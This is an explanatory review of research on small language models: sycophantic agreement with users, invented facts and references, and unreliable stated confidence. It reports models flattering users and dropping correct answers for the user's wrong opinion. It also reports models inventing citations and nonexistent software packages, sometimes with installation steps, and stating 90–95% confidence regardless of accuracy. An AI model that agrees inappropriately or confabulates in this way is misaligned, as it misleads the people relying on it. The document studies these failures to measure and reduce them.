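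Developers now often use a language model instead of human raters to score answers, and the instructions they give it can also lead it to reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this on a small model, Llama 3.2 3B. They chose 20 values, including supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an automatic judge favour sycophantic answers. After 1,000 training steps, models whose judge emphasised these values agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than models whose judge played them down. Randomly chosen values raised agreement in some cases and lowered it in others. A difference of about three points suggests a real but modest cause, since the researchers had picked the 20 values to produce the effect.

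### One word can change the answer

Chat models can echo a user's wording as well as their opinions. Sharma and colleagues asked five assistants to analyse famous poems that the user had credited to the wrong poet. The assistants often discussed a John Donne poem as Sylvia Plath's, for example, although they could name Donne when asked who wrote it. They also gave warmer feedback on the same text when the user claimed to have written it. Llama 2 70B, the only one of the five with a published size, is far too large to count as a small model.

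In Parikh's main experiment, models answered yes or no to 20 everyday decisions, each worded first as a plain question and then as a statement ending in "right?" or "maybe?". Parikh asked each model about both options in every decision so that a preference for one would cancel out. The experiment began in July 2026 with 45 models, and the October revision covers 106. On average, the models agreed with 48% of plain questions, 41% of statements ending in "right?" and 68% of those ending in "maybe?". Almost all the models (103 of 106) agreed more often with the tentative "maybe?" than with the confident "right?".

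Part of that gap arises because "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" can mean that Luna might be better, which is easy to accept for either name. The gap between the two endings narrowed from 27 to 21 points when the user instead said "I should go with Luna", which leaves less room for this reading.

The models that resist "right?" are mostly newer ones. In five of the six families that Parikh followed over time, early releases agreed with a "right?" question at least as often as with the plain question, while the latest releases agreed less often. The newer models seem to react to the form of the question rather than discount what the user wants. When the user said they had settled on an option and then asked a plain question about it, agreement rose by 24 points on average. It rose in 105 of the 106 models, including those that resisted "right?" most.

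Parikh doesn't break the results down by size, but six of the models have 14 billion parameters or fewer. Their rates of agreement, calculated from the study's results for each model, vary widely.

| Small model | Plain question | "right?" | "maybe?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 8B | 58% | 39% | 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 3% | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 26% | 30% | 62% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 47% | 61% | 70% |
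| MythoMax 13B | 56% | 88% | 93% |
| Phi-4 14B | 19% | 43% | 64% |

Granite 4.1 8B follows the pattern of the newest large models, while MythoMax and Phi-4 agree much more when the user adds "right?". Most of that increase comes from a tendency to write "yes". When Parikh had the models reply with A or B instead, the increase fell from 32 points to 4 in MythoMax and from 24 to 6 in Phi-4. A forced "no" can also be a refusal to choose, so the low figures for Granite 4.2 8B don't show that it disagrees with users. A reader judged that 24 of 47 longer replies beginning with "no" were refusals or meant "it depends".

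### What happens when the model plays a character

Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, had 13 models of 0.6 to 20 billion parameters play 275 characters, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators. To measure agreeableness, they had each model fill in a personality questionnaire for every character. They then presented 4,950 opinions and asked whether the model agreed.

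Nine of the 13 models agreed with the user more when playing a more agreeable character. The correlation between the character's agreeableness and the model's agreement reached 0.87 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.85 in OLMo 3 7B. Those two models' agreement varied only within a narrow range, since on average they agreed with just 5% and 6% of opinions while playing a character, compared with 36% and 12% without one. All nine models agreed less on average when playing a character, so an assigned role doesn't generally make a small model more compliant. The main exception was Gemma 3 1B, one of the other four models, whose agreement rose from 37% to 59%.

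Qwen3 0.6B agreed 100% of the time, with or without a character, so its agreement is no evidence that an opinion is right. The researchers classified replies by keywords and counted all agreement, including any with views the model would have expressed unprompted. The result could therefore come from a fixed habit of saying yes, like MythoMax's, rather than from sensitivity to the user.

Size had no clear effect across the rest of the group. Without a character, the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss agreed with 39% of opinions, close to the 37% for the 1-billion-parameter Gemma. In 2023, Wei and colleagues saw agreement grow with model size within one family, but this comparison of current small models from different developers doesn't show the same pattern.

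### Stored profiles and earlier conversation

Many chat products store a profile of the user or keep earlier conversations in the model's context. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 people use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest the user was at fault in any way.

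The agreement rate ranged from 30% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 73% for GPT-4.1 Mini when the five models, all too large for a laptop, had no information about the user. Adding a profile based on the person's conversations raised the rate by 45 percentage points in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 in GPT-4.1 Mini. Profiles barely changed Llama 4 Scout's rate, but real conversations raised it by 25 points, and even unrelated text of the same length raised it by 15. GPT-5.1's rate didn't change significantly with either profiles or real conversations.

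Jain and colleagues also asked participants to rate political explanations from two of the models. The explanations moved closer to a participant's own views only when the model could infer those views from the conversation. This gives some indirect support to Wei and colleagues' idea that echoing depends on the model's ability to infer the user's views.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a smaller average effect across 14 models. Placing a matching profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. A conversation with a different person also raised inappropriate agreement, while long analytical text lowered it slightly. So some of the effect may come from the conversation's personal tone, regardless of who the user is.

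### Where the user's opinion enters the calculation

A language model processes text through a stack of layers (32 in Llama 3.1 8B). At each word, every layer updates the hidden state, and the last layer's version determines the next token. Attention heads are small components within the layers that copy information from earlier words into the hidden state of later ones. Researchers can replace the output of a layer or head with its output from a different prompt and see whether the answer changes.

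In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested seven models of about 7 billion parameters on multiple-choice exam questions. When the user simply said they believed a wrong option was correct, the models chose that option 63.7% of the time on average, with a range from 46.6% to 95.1%. This figure includes questions the models would have got wrong anyway, so it doesn't measure how often they abandoned a correct answer. Three of the seven models, including Falcon 7B, aren't labelled as instruction-tuned.

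The user's claimed expertise had little effect on agreement. In most of the models, agreement with self-described beginners and experts differed by less than five points, and the largest difference in the detailed results was about seven, in Pythia 6.9B. In Llama 3.1 8B, the hidden states for beginners and experts were nearly identical, so the model had little basis for treating them differently. Grammatical person had a stronger effect, with agreement 13.6% higher on average when the user wrote "I believe" than when the prompt attributed the same belief to someone else. That fits Yao and colleagues' finding that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 followed a professor's opinion slightly less than the user's own.

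Wang and colleagues looked for where the user's opinion takes effect by reading off the answer that each layer's hidden state would produce if the calculation stopped there. In Llama 3.1 8B, the early layers favoured neither the true answer nor the user's. A difference between the two appeared at around layers 16 to 19, but when the prompt included an opinion, the model never strongly favoured the true answer. Replacing the hidden state at layer 32 with one from a prompt without the opinion reduced agreement by 36%. But layer 32 is the last layer, where the model has almost finished computing its answer, so this result is weak evidence of where the influence began.

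Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, found an earlier starting point in the tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They kept only questions that a model answered correctly on its own but got wrong after the user named another option. They then replaced its hidden state, one layer at a time, with the state from the plain question and measured how much of the original answer returned:

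$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{opinion}}}{\Delta_{\text{plain}} - \Delta_{\text{opinion}}}$$

Each $\Delta$ is the model's preference for its original answer over the user's, in logits. A recovery of 0 means the replacement changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the original preference. In Llama, recovery began to rise at about layer 12, although its answer didn't settle until layer 17.

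The two accounts are compatible because Wang and colleagues' method only detects information that a layer could already turn into an answer. According to Chen and colleagues, a few early heads first record which option the user favours, and later heads then retrieve that option instead of the correct one. The early signal works more like a pointer than a copy of the answer. When the researchers moved it into an unrelated question, it had only about a fifth of the effect of the later heads' output. Mostly the same heads were active when the user described hydrogen as the lightest and most abundant element without naming it, so the model isn't just repeating the user's words.

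Chen and colleagues could stop most of this agreement by disabling some of the early heads. In Llama, switching off a single head raised accuracy on questions with a wrong opinion by up to 44 percentage points and lowered accuracy on the plain questions by no more than 6. The gains from one head were smaller in Mistral and Gemma because the signal is spread over more heads. They reached 16 and 18 points, with losses of up to about 5. All these losses were measured on questions that the model had originally answered correctly, and the effect on writing, reasoning or ordinary conversation could be larger. Disabling the opinion heads may not help against a bare "Are you sure?", which works mostly through other heads that suppress the model's first answer.

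In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, seven of the ten strongest early heads of this kind are also among the ten strongest in the tuned version, so tuning didn't create the mechanism. The tuned model's ten strongest had more than twice the effect they had in the base model, while the heads that fetch answers barely changed. However, recovery measures only the share of the opinion's effect that passes through these heads. That share grew with tuning, but this doesn't show that the user's total influence did.

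### Training models to ignore the user's opinion

Wei and colleagues tried to reduce sycophancy with artificial training examples. They turned labelled data from 17 public collections into true and false claims, such as the claim that a given sentence expresses positive sentiment. They added an invented user who agreed or disagreed with each claim at random, then trained the model to give the correct answer whatever the user's opinion. They also removed claims that the model got wrong when no user opinion was included. If a model can't distinguish true claims from false ones, the correct answers agree or disagree with the user in no pattern it can learn.

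After this training, all the PaLM models repeated users' opinions less on the survey questions, by 4.7% to 10.0%, with a drop of 8.8% for the 8-billion-parameter model. On the false sums, the larger models gave nearly perfect answers whatever the user said, but the 8-billion model got worse and agreed with every false sum. Wei and colleagues suspect that it had guessed many of the training claims correctly, so filtering out the claims it got wrong still left many that it didn't know. Current models of that size are much more capable, and the method might work better on them, but a remedy that works for large models may not suit small ones.

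Other proposals change the preference training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking and rebalancing the ratings so that they don't reward agreement where a correction is needed. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* derives a version of the training that keeps sycophancy from rising above its level in the base model while staying as close as possible to the usual result. This version would not reduce the sycophancy already present in the base model. If supervised fine-tuning causes most of the increase in small models, as Parikh's results suggest, developers would also need to check the example conversations they use for it.

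A fix can also work only on the phrasing developers test it with. Parikh warns that a model trained against questions ending in "right?" could seem fixed while still giving in to a hesitant user. Granite 4.1 8B already behaves this way.

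## Why do small models invent facts, and which facts do they invent?

Small models invent facts most often when a question is about something obscure. They can store fewer facts than large models, and most of the facts they store appeared often in their training text. When a fact is missing, they usually answer anyway, because training and testing tend to reward a guess over "I don't know". A larger model is missing fewer facts, but it can be almost as likely to invent an answer when it is missing one.

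### How much a small model can store

To measure how much information models store, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of people who don't exist. A program picked each person's birth date, birthplace, university, degree subject and employer at random, so a model couldn't work out one detail from the others. This also let the researchers calculate how much there was to learn about each person, which was 47.6 bits, not counting the name. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

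The models, which had between 1 million and 500 million parameters, could store about two bits per parameter at every size, provided each fact appeared 1,000 times in training. At that rate, a 7-billion-parameter model could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than English Wikipedia and English textbooks contain. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites a later estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter.

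By the lower figure, a 4-billion-parameter model could store the details of more than 160 million people. Real models store far less, because web text doesn't repeat every fact 1,000 times and much of it isn't worth remembering. When Allen-Zhu and Li presented each fact only 100 times, storage fell to one bit per parameter. When they also mixed in seven parts of junk text for every part of useful text, storage of the useful facts fell by a further factor of 20. Presenting those facts 1,000 times made up for most of the loss, so junk text mainly reduces storage of facts that the training text seldom mentions.

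Compressing a model can also make it lose facts. Allen-Zhu and Li found that reducing a trained model from 16 bits per parameter to 8 had almost no effect on how much knowledge it stored, but reducing it to 4 cut that knowledge to about 0.7 bits per parameter. At those rates, 4 GB of memory could hold either a 4-billion-parameter model at 8 bits, which stores 8 billion bits of knowledge, or an 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, which stores only 5.6 billion. They tested only one compression method, on models far smaller than the ones people download, and newer methods may lose less.

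A model can't derive an arbitrary fact, so it has to store it. If a university could plausibly date from any of 500 years, storing the right year takes about 9 bits, and better training doesn't reduce that number. Li built a test of 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity. Across 93 open-weight models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the share of right answers rose with the logarithm of size, which accounted for 91% of the variation. Newer small models match much larger ones from a few years ago on many tests of reasoning. On Li's test, however, among 100 models with known release dates, newer ones showed no detectable improvement in recall over older ones of the same size.

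One of Li's filters removed any question that a stronger reference model missed and a weaker one got right, so the trend with model size is partly a result of how the questions were chosen. The filter seems less likely to have hidden progress over time.

### Why rare facts disappear first

Inside a model, a fact corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of hidden states, which typically has thousands of dimensions. A model learns far more facts than it has dimensions, so the directions have to overlap. Researchers call this superposition. When the model retrieves fact $i$, it also picks up a little of every other fact:

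$$r_i = v_i \cdot v_i + \sum_{j \neq i} v_i \cdot v_j$$

Here $v_i$ is the direction for fact $i$. The first term is the fact itself, and the sum is interference from all the other facts. Two random directions in a space with $N$ dimensions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{N}$, which is 3.2% for 1,000 dimensions and 1.6% for 4,000. Larger models generally have more dimensions and so less interference. Facts that come up often in training also leave a stronger signal. A small model can therefore retrieve a common fact but lose a rare one to interference.

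Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) used this account in *Predictable Confabulations* to choose a formula for how well models recall facts. They say their data are consistent with the account but don't claim to have derived the formula from it.

### A test on 8,913 scholarly references

Smith and colleagues asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and received 8,913 references. The topics ranged from energy, with 8.6 million works in the OpenAlex catalogue of scholarly publications, to school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32. An automated service called SourceVerify searched for each reference in OpenAlex, Google Scholar and other catalogues, then compared the title, authors, year, publication and identifier with the record it found. It gave each reference a score, which rose with matching details and fell with contradictory ones. A language model also judged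 whether the work was relevant to the topic. The researchers multiplied the two results to get a quality score between 0 and 1.

The team fitted a curve to the 16 models that have a known size and use all their parameters for every token:

$$\text{quality} = \sigma(1.48 \log_{10} P + 0.46 \log_{10} S - 5.19)$$

$P$ is the number of parameters in billions, $S$ is the number of works on the topic, and $\sigma$ converts the sum into a value between 0 and 1. The constants make sense only with $P$ in billions, because even a 1-billion-parameter model would score almost 1 on every topic if $P$ were the full count.

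For a model with 8 billion parameters and a topic with a million works, slightly fewer than climate change has, the size term is 1.48 × 0.90 = 1.34 and the topic term is 0.46 × 6 = 2.76. Subtracting 5.19 from their sum leaves −1.09, and σ(−1.09) is 0.25. The table gives the same calculation for other cases.

| Model size | Topic with a million works | Topic with a thousand works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.08 | 0.02 |
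| 8 billion | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| 70 billion | 0.57 | 0.25 |

According to the formula, moving from a topic with a million works to one with a thousand lowers quality as much as dividing the number of parameters by 8.6. An 8-billion-parameter model therefore does no better on a topic with a thousand works than a 1-billion-parameter model does on one with a million. Insecticide-treated bed nets for malaria, for example, has 1,331 works. An 8-billion-parameter model would need a topic with more than 200 million works to reach a quality of 0.5, far more than any of the 24 topics has.

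These scores give partial credit to a reference with the right title and the wrong year, so they aren't the share of references that are real. They are also averages, and individual small models vary widely around them. Across all topics, Smith and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B a score of 0.32 and Qwen3 8B 0.05, although the two are the same size. Gemma 3 12B scored 0.11 and Qwen3 14B scored 0.23, so the oldest of the four, Llama 3.1 8B, did best. The differences presumably come from training data and methods.

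Models didn't reliably recall facts better when they wrote out their reasoning first. Qwen3 8B's score rose from 0.05 to 0.11, but Qwen3 14B's fell from 0.23 to 0.17.

### From templates to half-remembered papers

Models at the bottom of the curve have learned what a reference looks like but can recall hardly any real ones. Llama 3.2 1B produced 215 references, and SourceVerify could verify only 22. Eight of the model's nine references on political science were to the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy* (1971), with different years of publication. Qwen3 8B used only 62 first-author surnames across 236 references, and it used "Smith" in all 24 topics. These models seem to fill in a template with common words and names.

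Recall improves gradually from there. The service fully verified 30% of the references from Llama at 8 billion parameters and could not verify 42%. The other 28% fell in between, and many were real papers with a wrong year, journal or co-author. A partly wrong reference can be harder to catch than a wholly invented one, because a search for the title finds a real paper. At 405 billion parameters, the service fully verified 72% of references and could not verify 13%.

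Large models also mix remembered and invented facts at the limits of their knowledge. In May 2024, Li found that GPT-4o had some knowledge of Hackergame, an annual hacking contest run by a student group at a Chinese university, but made up the names of its challenges.

The references that small models get right also tend to be to famous papers. The papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405B version. The small model would therefore be of little help in finding overlooked papers, even when its references are correct.

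### Limits of the formula

Scholarly references are only one kind of fact, so the constants may not hold for historical events or everyday knowledge. Model size and topic together explained 60% of the variation in quality, and size alone explained 42%. The number of works on a topic is a rough stand-in for how often the topic appears in the training data, which the researchers couldn't inspect. A low score doesn't prove that a fact is missing from the model, since models sometimes fail to retrieve facts they have stored.

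One of the team, Matthew Smith, co-founded SourceVerify and has a financial interest in it. To check the service, human reviewers rated 288 of the references, and Smith's own ratings were excluded. The reviewers agreed with SourceVerify on 94.4% of their ratings. In all 17 disagreements, it had failed to confirm a real paper. It never approved an invented one, so its errors make the models look slightly worse than they are.

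The prompt may have encouraged the models to invent references, because it asked for ten and told them to provide only the list. A model that could recall only three had no obvious way to indicate this. Across 912 combinations of model and topic, Smith and colleagues recorded one refusal, from GPT-5 Nano on biometric voter registration.

### Why models answer when they could abstain

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain why models guess even without such a prompt. A base model learns to imitate text, and sentences about birthdays usually contain a date, so the model learns to supply one. But nothing about a person's name reveals the right date. For arbitrary facts like this, Kalai and colleagues prove that the error rate has a lower limit of roughly

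$$\text{error rate} \geq s - \delta$$

where $s$ is the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text and $\delta$ measures how badly calibrated the model is. The full formula subtracts two more terms, which are small when there are many possible wrong answers and a lot of text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a well-calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if its training text contains no errors. The share that appears once matters because it is a good estimate of how much the text leaves out altogether.

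This limit applies to models of any size. Small models do worse than the limit because they also lose many facts that their training text mentioned several times.

A base model that always wrote "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but it would imitate ordinary text poorly, and its $\delta$ would be large. Instruction tuning doesn't have to imitate text, so it could teach a model to abstain. Kalai and colleagues point out that even a simple program can avoid inventing facts by answering a fixed list of questions and declining all others.

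"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that guessing survives instruction tuning because of how developers score models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examines give no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a model with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. Small models have more gaps in their knowledge, so they are in this position more often.

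Kalai and colleagues suggest telling the model that it should answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. If $p$ is the chance of being right, guessing then pays only when

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0,$$

which simplifies to $p > t$. With $t$ at 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points, and the model that is 30% sure would lose 6 points on average by guessing. The case for blaming benchmarks is an argument about incentives, though. Kalai and colleagues didn't train the same model under both scoring rules to see how much its guessing changed.

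A small model can abstain when it doesn't know an answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the paper, gives the example of a small model that knows no Māori and can say so when asked a question in Māori. A model that knows some Māori has to judge whether it knows enough to answer, which is harder. Some early results in OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* fit this. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the small reasoning model o1-mini answered fewer questions correctly than the larger GPT-4o but declined to answer more often.

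### How training can reinforce an invention

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers often train them with reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer. If the answer is right, this training makes the whole reply more likely, including any false statements in the reasoning. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, tested whether models learn those false statements. They trained six open models of 4 to 30 billion parameters on factual questions and collected false statements from replies that ended in a right answer.

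One study turned each false statement into a multiple-choice question, with three other plausible options, and checked how often the model chose it at different points in training. After the model had earned a reward for a reply containing the statement, it chose that statement 4.83 percentage points more often on average. For false statements on questions the model hadn't trained on, the rise was 0.17 points. Between 25% and 55% of the sentences in the models' reasoning contained a false statement, so the models had many to learn.

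Models learned a false statement almost as well when they had corrected it later in the same reply as when they had not. They also became less likely to reject it. When "none of the above" replaced one of the options and became the right choice, the models picked it 7.23 points less often after the reward than before. On one of the two question sets, Qwen3 4B's rate of picking it fell from 27% to 18%.

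The effect was strongest on hard questions, possibly because of how the training method scores replies. The method generates several replies to each question and scores each one by how many standard deviations it is above or below the group's average. If only one of eight replies is right, it scores about 2.6. If seven are right, each of them scores only about 0.4. Training therefore reinforces a false statement much more strongly when it happens to accompany a rare correct answer.

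Choosing a false statement from a list differs from volunteering it in conversation, but Atmakuru and Goyal also found that the models became more likely to produce these statements in response to the original question. The training still improved their accuracy on new questions by about 3 to 9 points, depending on the question set, so its overall effect wasn't harmful. The 4-billion-parameter model wasn't consistently more affected than the larger ones.

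### Does a larger model stop inventing?

If models invented facts only because they lacked knowledge, a large enough model would rarely invent anything. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) tested this in *Refusing the Impossible* by giving 17 open-weight models 270 programming requests that no one could fulfil. Some asked for something that contradicts a known theorem. Others named software that sounds real but doesn't exist, such as an invented package (a bundle of code that programmers can download and reuse). They counted how often the models made something up instead of refusing or giving a sound answer.

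| Model size | All requests | Theoretically impossible | Plausible but nonexistent software | JavaScript and Rust packages only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion | 77% | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14 to 32 billion | 51% | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion or more | 40% | 32% | 61% | 85% |

The last column is a subset of the one before it. Larger models were much better at recognising impossible tasks, but the largest still invented details for 85% of the nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages. DeepSeek-V3.2, with 671 billion parameters, did so for all 22. Two versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss, with about 20 and 120 billion parameters, both had an overall rate of 46%.

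A likely reason is that textbooks and articles often explain why certain tasks are impossible, and a larger model retains more of these explanations. But hardly any text lists packages that nobody has published. To refuse, a model has to detect that a name is unfamiliar and treat that as a reason to stop. MiniMax-M3, a 428-billion-parameter reasoning model, did this better than the others, with a rate of 31% on nonexistent software, but it sometimes reasoned for so long that it never gave an answer.

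The table may exaggerate the benefit of size. All four models in the smallest group date from 2023 or 2024, while most of the larger ones are newer. The researchers also compressed every model up to 32 billion parameters to 4 bits per parameter and ran the larger ones at full precision. Qwen2.5-Coder is a fairer comparison because its 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions are from the same year and both ran at 4 bits. The larger version made things up on 37% of requests and the smaller on 69%, so size seems to help within that family.

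Answers to these requests also mix confabulation with something close to sycophancy, because the user introduces the false name and the model then adds details of its own. When a user asked about a nonexistent package called @secure-io/sanitize, MiniMax-M3 described it as a Microsoft library and gave installation instructions. An attacker could register an invented name like this and wait for people to install it, so developers should look up an unfamiliar package before using it.

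How often models made things up also varied with the wording of the request. They did so on 64% of requests that presented the task as routine work on internal documentation, compared with 43% when the user said they were learning the language. Each request appeared in only one wording, so some of this difference could come from the tasks themselves. Models mishandled misspelled names of real packages only 14% of the time, but they invented details for 94% of the nonexistent JavaScript packages.

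Two-thirds of the inventions came with no warning. In another 19%, the model said that the package might not exist or that the task might be impossible, and then wrote the code anyway. The two weakest models, CodeLlama 7B and CodeGemma 7B, gave such warnings with only 4% of their inventions, while the three models that invented least gave them with 29%.

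## Does the confidence a small model states tell you anything?

The confidence most small models state tells you very little. They give a number around 90% or 95% for almost every answer, even on hard questions, so it barely separates right answers from wrong ones. Larger models often look better calibrated, but much of that improvement comes from being right more often. Some recent training methods make stated confidence more informative, at least on the tests their developers chose.

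### A nearly constant number

Shen had eleven small models answer multiple-choice questions and give a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. The questions came from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and TruthfulQA, whose wrong options reflect common misconceptions. The models made 25,168 predictions in all. Shen used 200 questions from each set to fit corrections and measured the results on the remaining 1,271 ARC-Challenge questions and 617 TruthfulQA questions.

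In the version of TruthfulQA that Shen used, the right option came first in all 817 questions, so a model that always chose the first option would have had a perfect score. Shuffling the options before testing cut that strategy's score to 24.8%.

Every model's median confidence was between 80% and 100% on both sets, while accuracy ranged from 22% to 92%. The table shows the three Gemma 3 models.

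| Model | Questions | Right | ECE | Average confidence (estimate) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | Science | 25.5% | 0.687 | 94% | 0.516 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Misconceptions | 23.7% | 0.675 | 91% | 0.489 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Science | 72.6% | 0.224 | 95% | 0.544 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Misconceptions | 41.2% | 0.541 | 95% | 0.527 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Science | 89.2% | 0.068 | 96% | 0.509 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Misconceptions | 67.1% | 0.262 | 93% | 0.640 |

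The estimate of average confidence is accuracy plus ECE. That sum is exact if a model is overconfident at every confidence level, and too high otherwise.

Gemma 3 1B got 25.5% of the science questions right, about the same as guessing, but its average confidence was about 94%. This gap gives it an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.687. Its AUROC of 0.516 means its confidence was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

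Gemma 3 12B has a tenth of that ECE on the same questions, but its average confidence is almost the same. Its ECE is lower because its accuracy is 64 percentage points higher, and so closer to its stated confidence. The 12-billion-parameter model still got about one science question in nine wrong, and its confidence, with an AUROC of 0.509, was almost no help in identifying the wrong answers.

Stated confidence hardly changes with difficulty either. Gemma 3 4B answered 73% of science questions correctly and 41% of questions about misconceptions, but its average confidence was about 95% on both.

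The other families follow the same pattern. Models under 2 billion parameters had AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.53, and the best result in the study was 0.655, for Qwen2.5 14B on science. Llama 3.2 1B often gave no number, and only 71.6% of its replies included a usable confidence. When Shen reworded the prompt for three models and repeated the misconception test, median confidence stayed at 90% to 95% and AUROC at 0.54 to 0.58, so the original wording doesn't seem to have caused the poor results.

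### What rescaling can and cannot repair

If a model states too much confidence, a developer can collect questions with known answers and fit a formula that lowers the confidence figures to bring them closer to the model's actual accuracy. Shen proves that this can't improve the ranking of answers as long as the formula always turns a higher figure into a higher figure. Suppose the formula changes 95% to 60% and 90% to 40%. A cut-off of 50% on the new scale then selects the same answers as a cut-off of 93% on the old one. The AUROC stays the same, and so do the possible trade-offs between how many questions the model answers and how many of those it gets wrong.

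Temperature scaling is the simplest formula of this kind. Its temperature is separate from the setting that controls how randomly a model picks tokens.

$$\hat{c} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{logit}(c)}{T}\right), \qquad \mathrm{logit}(c) = \log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Here $c$ is the stated confidence, $\hat{c}$ is the corrected one, and $\sigma$ turns log-odds back into a probability. Raising $T$ brings the log-odds closer to zero, which corresponds to 50%. A stated 95% has log-odds of 2.94. It becomes 57% when $T$ is 10 and 51% when $T$ is 100, and no temperature brings it below 50%.

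Corrected confidence that stays above 50% is too high for a model that is right less than half the time. Only 25.5% of Gemma 3 1B's answers are right, so if all its corrected numbers stay above 50%, its ECE can't fall below 0.245. With the best temperature, its ECE was still 0.262. In eight of the 22 pairs of model and question set, the search for the best temperature reached the highest value Shen allowed.

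Platt scaling adds a constant that can shift all the numbers down:

$$\hat{c} = \sigma\bigl(a\,\mathrm{logit}(c) + b\bigr)$$

With $a$ at 1 and $b$ at −4.02, Platt scaling turns a stated 95% into 25.5%. It cut Gemma 3 1B's expected calibration error (ECE) on science from 0.687 to 0.030. The model's AUROC remained 0.516, where 0.5 is chance, so a reader can tell from the corrected confidence that the model is mostly guessing, but not which guesses are right.

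A low expected calibration error (ECE) is weak evidence that a model's confidence is useful. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found an ECE of about 0.04 both for stated confidence and for agreement between repeated answers. But agreement between answers had more than twice the resolution of stated confidence, where resolution measures how much accuracy differs from one confidence level to another.

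A correction also has to fit both the model and the kind of question. For Qwen2.5 7B, the best temperature was 0.97 on science, which changes almost nothing, and 8.94 on misconceptions, which lowers a confidence of 95% to 58%. Across the 14 pairs of model and question set where temperature scaling could work, Shen found an average ECE of 0.157 with a single temperature for all of them, 0.155 with one per question set and 0.072 with one per pair. This kind of correction therefore suits a fixed, repetitive task much better than ordinary conversation, where the user moves between subjects and has no set of known answers for each.

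### When the model may answer alone

One such use is deferral, where the model answers a question if its confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise passes the question to a person. The system's owner decides what share of the model's answers may be wrong, then looks for a threshold that keeps errors within that limit.

A threshold can look safe by luck. Suppose the error budget is 20%, and at one threshold the model answers 100 test questions and gets 10 wrong. A model with a true error rate of 20% would do this well only about 0.6% of the time. If the developer tried only that threshold, the result would pass a test that allows a 5% chance of wrongly calling a threshold safe. But a developer who tries 20 thresholds has 20 chances of a lucky result. Shen's method divides the 5% equally among them, which leaves 0.25% for each, so the same result fails because 0.6% is above that limit.

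Of the 22 pairs of model and question set, three qualified at a budget of 20%.

| Model and questions | Share answered alone | Errors in those answers | Errors if it answered everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, science | 99.8% | 8.1% | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, science | 93.3% | 10.8% | 12.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, misconceptions | 43.6% | 14.2% | 21.5% |

In the first two rows, the models qualified mainly because they were already accurate enough. Confidence made a substantial difference only in the third, where it reduced the error rate by a third but left more than half of the questions to a person. In one case, a model gave a wrong answer to a question about domestic violence law and stated 90% confidence. Platt scaling lowered that to 69.6%, below the certified threshold of 70.2%, so the system correctly left the question to a person. The same formula turned a stated 100% into 94%.

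No pair qualified at an error budget of 10%. Qwen2.5 14B's measured error rate on science was below 10%, but 200 questions are too few to show that its true rate is. A model with a true error rate of exactly 10% would get 16 or fewer of 200 questions wrong about one time in five. Small samples can also exclude good models. Gemma 3 12B was wrong on only 10.8% of the science test questions but didn't qualify at 20%, perhaps because it did worse on the 200 questions used to choose the threshold.

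The guarantee covers only questions of the same kind as those 200. Shen tested five models on the misconception questions using thresholds chosen on science questions. Before any correction, all five exceeded the 20% budget, Qwen2.5 14B by 1.3 percentage points and Gemma 3 4B by 30.6.

### The same pattern on open trivia questions

People rarely ask chat models multiple-choice questions, which supply answers to choose from. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, asked seven instruction-tuned models 524 trivia questions without options. The models had 3 to 9 billion parameters and included versions of Llama 3, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2. Cacioli publicly registered the predictions before running the main test, which makes it harder to pick a favourable analysis afterwards.

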